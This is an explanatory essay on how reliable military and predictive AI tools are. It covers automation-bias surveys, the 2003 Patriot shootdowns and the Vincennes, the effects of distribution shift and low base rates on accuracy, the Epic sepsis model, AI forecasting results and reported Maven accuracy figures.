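The civilians were part of a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more selective. They scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

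People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. The rate peaked near the average score, so the people most willing to follow the AI were fairly typical members of the public.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that people who know a little about AI over-trust it most. But the curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it measures how much people relied on the AI, not how often that reliance was mistaken. Another of their results is more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who did badly during practice, the share who used the AI's advice well rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

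The cadets' average score for AI background was 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.25 for the young civilians. That would put the cadets past the peak of the curve, although the researchers calculated the score slightly differently in the second study. But AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point model. If the cadets' education protected them, it may have been through something other than knowledge of AI, such as practice in making decisions under pressure.

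Cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians about AI's benefits but more cautious about its accuracy. Net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) that AI has many beneficial applications was 88 points among cadets and 73 among civilians. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was minus 7 among cadets and plus 27 among civilians.

Paul Lushenko's research on attitudes in the US military points the same way. He and Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets about future war, and he later ran an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as finding that military participants trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how armed forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but people who favour careful oversight in a survey can still accept a machine's output when they have only a minute to decide.

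### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. It follows rules that engineers wrote rather than a model trained on data, so it isn't AI in the modern sense. But its crews, like many operators of military AI now, had to supervise a machine that classifies targets and stop it when it was wrong.

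On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

The error began with the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which identifies an aircraft as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The device had failed, probably because it lost power, although FlightGlobal reports that it seemed to the crew to be working normally.

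The Patriot's computer then classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from the way it was flying. The British government described the computer's rules for recognising these missiles as "wide classification criteria" (quoted in The Register, 2004). Such a missile would have threatened the battery itself, so the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

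Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, firing doctrine and training were also important factors.

Two days later, another Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. Its pilot attacked the battery, and nobody was hurt.

About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how a safeguard added after the Tornado's loss failed to prevent this. Commanders wanted a second look at each target before launch, so they had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but it couldn't launch anything until someone made a launcher ready.

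Then interference between radars made the system display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that his order would cause a launch or forgot in the heat of the moment.

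These crews were looking for a few missiles among many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of major combat, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles, according to a SpaceNews report on a review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. When real threats are so rare, even occasional misclassifications can account for a large share of the alarms.

Iraq probably launched more than nine missiles. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 launches. The board's nine seem to be the ones that threatened areas the Patriots defended, and the batteries engaged all of them, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*.

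For a Patriot crew with a minute to decide whether to fire, the error rate per engagement matters more than the rate per flight, because it shows how far to trust the system when it recommends firing. Patriots fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those destroyed friendly aircraft. The rate per flight is far lower, at two mistakes in 41,000 flights, but it measures the danger to pilots.

### Hawley's diagnosis

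John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's investigation of the human causes of the shootdowns. The shootdowns did not surprise him, because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. A member of the official inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

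Hawley traces the problem to the Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes, and there would be little else in the sky to hit. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles can all be present, and its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army understood some of this at first, and when it fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

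That changed after the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an engagement. The Army was convinced that the system worked, even though crews had reported near misses with friendly aircraft. It then reduced crews' training and level of experience. The Army went into a later war trusting the system because of its performance in the Gulf, although there were now far more friendly aircraft for each missile.

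Training made the problem worse. An Army inquiry criticised it for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. Crews qualified by completing procedures correctly and had little practice with cases where the computer was wrong. Patriot soldiers also moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if someone has to approve each shot.

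A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of job because they can't stay alert for hours while nothing happens, and when something does, they have to work out the whole situation in seconds. He thought it wrong to recommend a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, because the crews had done what their training taught them.

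These soldiers did over-trust a machine, but largely because their army had taught them to. This failure differs from the one the West Point experiment measured. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin make the same distinction, noting that procedures requiring soldiers to trust an algorithm too much would cause harm even if individual operators weren't biased. Cadets who resist bad advice in a survey might follow it in a unit that rewards quick agreement during drills.

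Hawley doesn't oppose automated weapons altogether. If an enemy fires a large number of ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on checking each one could be overwhelmed. In that case, trusting the system too little could lead to more deaths than trusting it too much.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's approach

The US Navy's Aegis is another air-defence system that can identify targets and fire without human action. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was using Aegis in the Strait of Hormuz while fighting Iranian boats. Its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

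An Iranian airliner took off and appeared on the ship's radar. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that it was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and identified it as an F-14 fighter. About four minutes after it appeared, the crew decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, presents this case as the opposite of the Patriot failures, because people overrode a machine that was right. It compares how the two services used similar technology. Both systems let operators identify targets by hand, have the computer identify them, or let the computer fire unless someone intervenes, but the services had different expectations of how crews would use these options.

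| | Army practice with Patriot | Navy practice with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decision-maker | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favoured human decisions |
| Identifying a target | Crews learned to trust the computer's classification | Several qualified sailors took part, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Emphasised rote drills | Warned that identification equipment could fail |
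| Failure | Crews accepted false classifications in 2003 | A crew misjudged an airliner despite correct data in 1988 |

The Navy's approach looks safer for an unproven system, since it prepares sailors for machine errors. But a 1991 Navy training manual also told them to assume an aircraft was hostile if it had not given the correct IFF response and time was short. A crew following that advice could have fired on the Tornado too. Being sceptical of a machine protects people only if operators have time to get better information and a safe default for when they can't.

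The comparison shows that an organisation can change the kind of mistake its crews are likely to make without changing the technology much. It doesn't show which service made fewer mistakes overall, because ships and land batteries work in different conditions and a few famous disasters don't give a rate of error for either system.

It is also unclear whether the Vincennes crew distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian. *Machine Failing* (winter 2024/2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, makes the narrower claim that Aegis supplied accurate data, including the aircraft's altitude. Algorithm aversion is a plausible explanation if the crew ignored a screen that clearly said "civilian", but the display may be more to blame if they misread a series of numbers.

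Ding gives evidence for the second possibility. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work it out during a battle by comparing altitude readings taken at different times, either in their heads or on paper. Some analysts think the sailors mistook the airliner's shrinking distance for falling altitude.

According to another reconstruction, the crew may have been looking at the wrong aircraft. Aegis labels each aircraft with a track number, and it may have automatically given the airliner a new one. The old number then went to a US Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. When the Vincennes crew asked for an update on the old number, they would have received accurate information about a plane that really was descending. In that case they believed the machine's output rather than rejecting it, and had no warning that the number now referred to a different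 plane.

### Did the software set the crews up to fail?

Ding argues that the causes of such accidents often arise years before anyone fires a missile. The US military has traditionally bought software in stages, an approach engineers call the waterfall model. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators test it near the end. By the time they find a problem, changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so the military fields the system anyway and leaves the crew to deal with the problem.

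The history of Aegis supports this account. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems, fought unsuccessfully for a display that showed whether aircraft were climbing or descending. He recalls that the Navy would review a long requirements document and then come back for one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also found that crews in sea tests could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. The auditors finished their interviews months before the airliner was shot down and published their report three weeks after, so hindsight did not influence what they heard.

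The Patriot also had known problems. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's identification system had performed poorly in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Earlier tests had also shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have made the Patriot much safer, because they would still have had very little time to overrule it and very little information to go on.

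Hawley agrees with part of this explanation. He too criticises the Pentagon for leaving most evaluation until a system is nearly finished, and he sees the same pattern in the Patriot's successors. Ding accepts that Patriot crews were inexperienced and relied too heavily on the computer. Hawley and Ding differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done with the same machine.

In the earlier formula for errors that get through, $N \times e \times (1 - c)$, bad software raises the error rate $e$ and biased operators lower the share caught, $c$. But bad software can also limit $c$, because even a careful operator can't catch an error if nothing on the screen reveals it.

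Investigators can separate the explanations by reconstructing what each crew could see. Over-trust is a good explanation for a decision to fire if the display showed clear evidence that the target was friendly and the crew had time to read it. Otherwise, more vigilance would not have helped. An Army board decided that the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight, since evidence that is obvious to an investigator may not be to someone with seconds to act.

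Simulators offer a stronger test because researchers can change the crew and the software separately. Suppose ordinary crews with the original display catch 20% of false targets. If expert crews with the same display catch 70%, the main problem is training. If the experts catch 25%, but ordinary crews with a redesigned display catch 70%, the main problem is the software. Researchers could also tell some ordinary crews that the computer often makes mistakes. If that warning alone made them catch many more false targets, they must already have had the information they needed but trusted the computer too much to use it.

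The Patriot's later history can't settle the matter, because the Army changed several things at once. It updated the software and displays, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. That might mean the system is too hard to supervise, as Ding's argument suggests. But Hawley also noted that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, so nobody yet knew what a well-prepared crew could do.

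## Why do predictions that pass testing fail in use?

A model can make few mistakes in testing and many in the field because a test measures how often the model is right on one particular set of cases. The result is a good guide to performance in use only if the cases in use resemble those in the test and the test measured what the buyer cares about. This problem is separate from crew complacency and poor displays, which can explain why people miss a model's mistakes.

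Edgar Jatho and Joshua Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, argue that recognising targets in battle is a different task from identifying vehicles on flash cards, though they accept that a model may outscore people on the cards. They were responding to General Mike Murray, who led the US Army's modernisation command. He had supposed that a gunner had to identify 90% of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, and he couldn't imagine a well-trained algorithm failing to beat that. In battle, lenses get dirty, video feeds drop out and the enemy tries to deceive. Training a model on one kind of image distortion can bring it up to human performance on that kind, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other kinds.

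### Distribution shift

Distribution shift, which made the desert-trained classifier unreliable in snow, comes in several forms. Suppose an army trains a model to predict which trucks will break down within a month, using their engine temperature, vibration and mileage. Write $x$ for these readings and $y$ for the outcome, a breakdown or none. The probability of seeing a given pair of readings and outcome can be split in two ways:

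$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common the readings are, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how likely a truck with those readings is to break down. $P(y)$ is how common breakdowns are, and $P(x \mid y)$ is how often trucks that break down show those readings.

The inputs, $P(x)$, change if the trucks move from a mild climate to the Arctic. Cold may affect engines the same way it always has, but the model was not trained on data from cold engines. A committee of the US National Academies similarly says in *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in freezing weather. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany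 or Russia, where the landscape looks very different.

The frequencies, $P(y)$, change if the army buys newer trucks that show the same symptoms before a breakdown but break down less often. Say the model flags 80% of the trucks that are about to fail and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In an old fleet of 1,000 trucks where 20% fail, it flags 160 correctly and 80 wrongly, so two-thirds of its warnings are right. In a new fleet of the same size where 2% fail, it flags 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 14% of its warnings are right. Mechanics would think the model had got worse, although it still flags 80% of the trucks that are about to fail and 10% of the others.

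The relation between input and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, changes if the army fits engines that run hotter by design. A temperature that used to indicate a problem is now normal. Probasco and colleagues describe a similar change in 2020, when the pandemic altered people's habits and civilian models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail.

Engineers can look for changed inputs before any truck fails by comparing new readings with old ones, but a change in how those readings relate to failures appears only in the outcomes. Even changed inputs can be hard to notice. The National Academies committee points out that shifts are often gradual, as when dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images slowly changes. An update to a sensor's software can also cause a shift, so a routine improvement to a camera could make the model less accurate.

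### Why stated confidence stays high

Many classifiers attach a percentage to each label. The percentages are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that 80% of the vehicles labelled "launcher, 80%" are launchers. Developers usually check this on test data, but the check doesn't cover data that differs in kind from the test data.

Consider a toy classifier that separates missile launchers from water tankers by length alone. Its developers trained it on vehicles between 8 and 12 metres long, and launchers tended to be the longer ones. For a vehicle $L$ metres long, its confidence that the vehicle is a launcher is

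$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(L - 10)}}.$$

The classifier gives its label for an 11-metre vehicle a probability of 88%, which may be about right. It gives its label for a 15-metre civilian lorry 99.995%, although the training data contained no lorries and nothing of that length. The percentage is so high because the lorry is very far from the dividing line between launchers and tankers, and the formula measures only that distance, not how closely a vehicle resembles the training data. The classifier also can't answer "neither", because its percentages for the two labels must add up to 100.

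Real image classifiers use many features besides length, but they can fail in the same way. According to the National Academies committee, AI models can't reliably detect when an input is outside the data they learned from.

Confidence can also mislead when the vehicles themselves are familiar and only their frequencies change. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were launchers, and the classifier's 90% was accurate there. That is odds of 9 to 1. In the field, only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. To correct the odds, multiply them by the ratio of the new background odds to the old ones:

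$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.01/0.99}{0.5/0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

Odds of 0.09 to 1 are a probability of about 8%, but the screen would still show 90%. An engineer could easily fix this if the army knew what share of the vehicles were launchers, but an army that knew this would have less need of the classifier.

### Proxies that miss the target

When developers can't observe what they want to know, they need a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. An ordinary test won't reveal a bad proxy, because the test usually relies on the same one.

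Suppose a defence ministry wants software to find insider threats, employees who may leak secrets or sabotage its work. The developers train the model on people whom investigators caught, because the ministry has no list of everyone who betrayed it. Imagine that past staff included 100 real threats and that investigators caught 40 of them, mostly people who copied large numbers of files at night. The model flags 36 of those 40 but only 6 of the other 60, because they were more careful.

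The model finds 90% of known threats in the test, but only 42 out of 100 threats in reality. The test also counts the 54 careful traitors the model misses as loyal employees it correctly left alone. A second test on a fresh sample of the same records would give the same inflated result. To discover the problem, the ministry would need evidence from another source, such as thorough investigations of people chosen at random.

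### Low base rates

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that a tool should flag. When it is very low, even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose the ministry screens 100,000 cleared staff, of whom 50 are real threats. This time the tool does catch 90% of threats, and it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats (50) | 45 | 5 |
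| Everyone else (99,950) | about 1,000 | about 98,950 |

The tool flags about 1,045 people, and 45 of them are threats. Only about 4% of its alerts are right. In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of real cases the tool catches and $f$ the share of other cases it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{b s}{b s + (1 - b) f}.$$

Testing can easily hide this. Developers often build a test set with many of the cases they want to find, because a realistic one would contain very few. With 500 threats and 500 loyal staff, the same tool would flag 450 threats and 5 loyal people, and 99% of its alerts would be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The tool classifies about 99% of the ministry's staff correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99.95%.

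A tool like this can still be useful, because one in 23 of the employees it flags is a threat, compared with one in 2,000 of all employees. A second check that is just as accurate and makes independent mistakes would leave investigators with about 40 threats and 10 loyal people. That is a good result if the checks are discreet, but if the ministry suspends people's clearance on the first alert, it would punish about 1,000 loyal staff. For even half of the first alerts to be right, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about one loyal employee in 2,200.

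A predictive policing system was also inaccurate in use. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu, The Markup, 2023) examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported.

That success rate is far too low to direct patrols efficiently, but the software may still have predicted better than chance. Each prediction covered a small area during a single shift, when any given type of crime is rare. If random guesses had been right 0.1% of the time, the software could have been several times better than chance and still nearly useless. A fair audit would compare it with a simple alternative, such as a map of last year's crimes. Reported crime is also an incomplete measure of actual crime, since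 people don't report every crime.

### Scarce and unrepresentative data about war

Probasco and colleagues observe that weather forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead, even though forecasters have enormous amounts of good data and understand the physics well. Armies trying to predict combat have much less to work with, because wars are few, they differ from each other, and no one records them thoroughly. Probasco and colleagues cite research which found that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated.

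A test on few cases gives uncertain results even if it is otherwise fair. If a model detects 9 of 10 launchers, its measured success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it detects 900 of 1,000, the interval is roughly 88% to 92%. A thousand photographs of the same ten launchers don't narrow the interval that much, because they share the same vehicles, crews and hiding places. A supplier could truthfully advertise a test on 1,000 images even though it is closer to a test on ten cases.

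More data doesn't help if it is unrepresentative. CSET warns that sensor placement and enemy deception can skew military data. For example, an army only has pictures of the enemy launchers it found, which are probably the worst hidden. A model trained and tested on those pictures could score very well and still miss most of the launchers that crews have hidden well in forests.

Exercises and simulations can fill some of the gaps, but they don't reliably show how a real enemy would behave. The soldiers who play the enemy in an exercise belong to one's own army and may think like it, and a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect a real one to.

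### The Epic sepsis model

One of the most widely used predictive models in American medicine performed much worse in practice than its supplier had claimed. This happened even though hospitals have far more data than armies and often learn within days whether a prediction was right.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

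Researchers measured how well Epic's sepsis prediction model ranks patients by using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right, according to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic's fact sheet had given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

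Part of the problem was that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, a proxy that a researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* called imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong; Epic and the researchers had measured different things. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on them can score well by detecting what the doctor has already noticed.

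External checks of this first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A later meta-analysis covered 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, and no tool averaged above 0.79, TechTarget reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* concluded that the tools did worse in real use, and less consistently, than Epic's own figures indicated.

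In 2022, Epic released a second version, which it adapts to each hospital system's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems, while the first version ran silently in the background. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

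| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score needed to catch 60% | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new results are consistent with the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. This is good evidence that developers can fix a model that failed, at least when they have plenty of local data and outcomes to check the model against.

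The table also shows why each hospital still needs its own test. Michigan needed an alert score of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's score of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon. The model ranked patients less well in Oregon, but sepsis was more than three times as common there as at MetroHealth, which outweighed the worse ranking.

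Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the figures exclude patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A tool that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches only about 42% of the total. The researchers also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. This avoided a problem in the other study, where alerts could have prompted the tests and treatments that researchers used to identify sepsis. Dutta's team applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to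 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. At one alert setting, the model caught 82% of cases under the definition it was trained on, and 11% of its alerts were correct.

The scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At the setting just described, the hospital would send an alert at a score of 9. A nurse who read the score as a percentage would misjudge the risk for nearly every patient.

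More than 100 health organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues. Researchers had published its poor results four years earlier. This happened in a field where outside researchers can test products and publish what they find.

### Does AI still classify well and predict poorly?

In 2020, Verbruggen ranked classification as what AI does best and predicting social outcomes as what it does worst. Her view of prediction fitted the evidence of the time. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid studied COMPAS, commercial software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. They recruited people online to make the same prediction from short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, with each person judging 50. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. The recruits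 averaged 62% individually and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers. A simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's situation. So the software predicted reoffending poorly, but people often did worse. These studies also measured reoffending by new arrests or similar records, which are proxies for crimes committed.

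Forecasting of public events has changed much more. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal cup on Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants had forecast, for example, whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre construction and how much oil would cost. AI systems also finished second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Like the other AI systems, it used large language models, which can read far more news than a person, and much faster.

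The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus separately compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. That lead could easily be due to chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

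Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

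Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The paper also notes that many of the questions concern well-documented subjects, such as sports results and temperatures, and that one earlier model's forecasts almost exactly matched the market prices it had been given.

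Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast, but it isn't much use where no market exists. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was shown, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median forecast was among them, so this limit is not unique to AI.

Some stronger claims rest on backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that Metaculus distrusts these results because information about the outcome can leak into the test. The live competitions don't have this problem, and their results alone show that AI now forecasts many short-term public events about as well as very good human forecasters.

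Verbruggen's ranking therefore no longer works as a general rule. AI can match experts at forecasting elections or prices, while an image classifier that does well on one video of a war can misidentify most vehicles in the next. "Prediction" also covers very different tasks, including calculating where a ballistic missile will land, which is reliable because it rests on physics. A forecast that matches those of human experts can still be inaccurate, because some events are hard for everyone to predict.

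### Forecasting an enemy who hides and adapts

The competitions have clear questions, plenty of public information and outcomes that almost nobody is trying to hide from the forecasters. Some military intelligence questions are similar, such as whether a government will call up its reservists by a certain date or whether a port will reopen. AI's skill should carry over best to these questions.

Accuracy in testing should carry over less well to questions about what an enemy commander will do next. He hides his preparations, so the useful evidence may never appear in any source the AI can read. He can also plant false evidence. A system that reads thousands of reports gains little if most of them repeat the same planted rumour, and it may become more confident because so many reports agree.

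Predictions can also fail because the enemy adapts. Suppose convoys supply a town by a northern road on 80% of nights and a southern road on the rest. A model can be right 80% of the time by always predicting the northern road. The army uses the prediction to set ambushes, the enemy notices, and soon only 30% of convoys go north, so the model is right only 30% of the time. The army can retrain it, but the enemy can switch again. If the enemy chooses the road by tossing a coin each night, no forecaster can be right more than half the time in the long run. Probasco and colleagues call this irreducible uncertainty and compare it to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors.

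Real commanders can't choose at random among all their options, because terrain, fuel and habit constrain them. A forecaster who knows that a bridge can't carry heavy trucks has an advantage that the enemy can't easily remove. How much better than chance AI can predict commanders' choices therefore has to be measured, and forecasting tournaments on public events don't measure it.

Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as how the enemy would respond if they destroyed a bridge rather than leaving it alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article appeared. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was worse than the top superforecasters at these questions.

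Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose that in past records, enemies usually retreated after losing a bridge. Losing the bridge may have made them retreat, or their opponents may have tended to destroy bridges when they were already winning. A forecaster could correctly predict a retreat in both cases, but destroying the bridge would help only in the first.

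Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, according to Astral Codex Ten. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs. Armies could do the same in computer wargames, ideally against human opponents who try to mislead the forecasting system. This would test whether the system can tell cause from coincidence when opponents are deceiving it, but the results would apply only to opponents who behave as they do in a game.

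## How accurate have military AI tools been in operations?

Public figures on the accuracy of military AI are scarce. Most describe Maven's models, and they come largely from the Pentagon's own tests or from insiders who spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson. They measure different things, so a model that scores 60% on one measure isn't necessarily better than one that scores 30% on another.

### Maven's object recognition

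The most quoted comparison comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that developed the Maven Smart System.

Most other figures come from Manson's book and have reached the public through reviews and news reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), for example, summarises an article in The Intercept that cites the book.

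| Result | Models and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of detections wrong | Early models in Somalia, from late 2017 | Manson, via Kraus |
| Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% | First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Manson, via Bot Mutiny |
| 70% success | Models used in Afghanistan | Manson, via *Point, click, destroy* |
| 30% success | The same models in the Philippines | Manson, via *Point, click, destroy* |
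| Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Ukraine, long after Maven arrived there | Manson, via *Point, click, destroy* |
| About 60% correct | Pentagon data published in 2024 | Bloomberg, via Military Times |
| Below 30% correct | The same data, in bad weather or poor visibility | Bloomberg, via Military Times |

A hypothetical example shows why these figures are hard to compare. An area contains 100 vehicles, and the software draws 90 boxes to mark them. It labels 60 vehicles correctly, gives 15 others the wrong label, and puts the last 15 boxes on rocks and shadows. The software has detected 75% of the vehicles and correctly identified 60% of them. It got 67% of its boxes right and correctly labelled 80% of the vehicles it detected. A supplier and a critic could therefore truthfully report 80% and 60% for the same results.

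The Somali figure refers to boxes, while the Pentagon's 60% seems to refer to objects, so we can't use them to measure how much Maven improved between 2017 and 2024.

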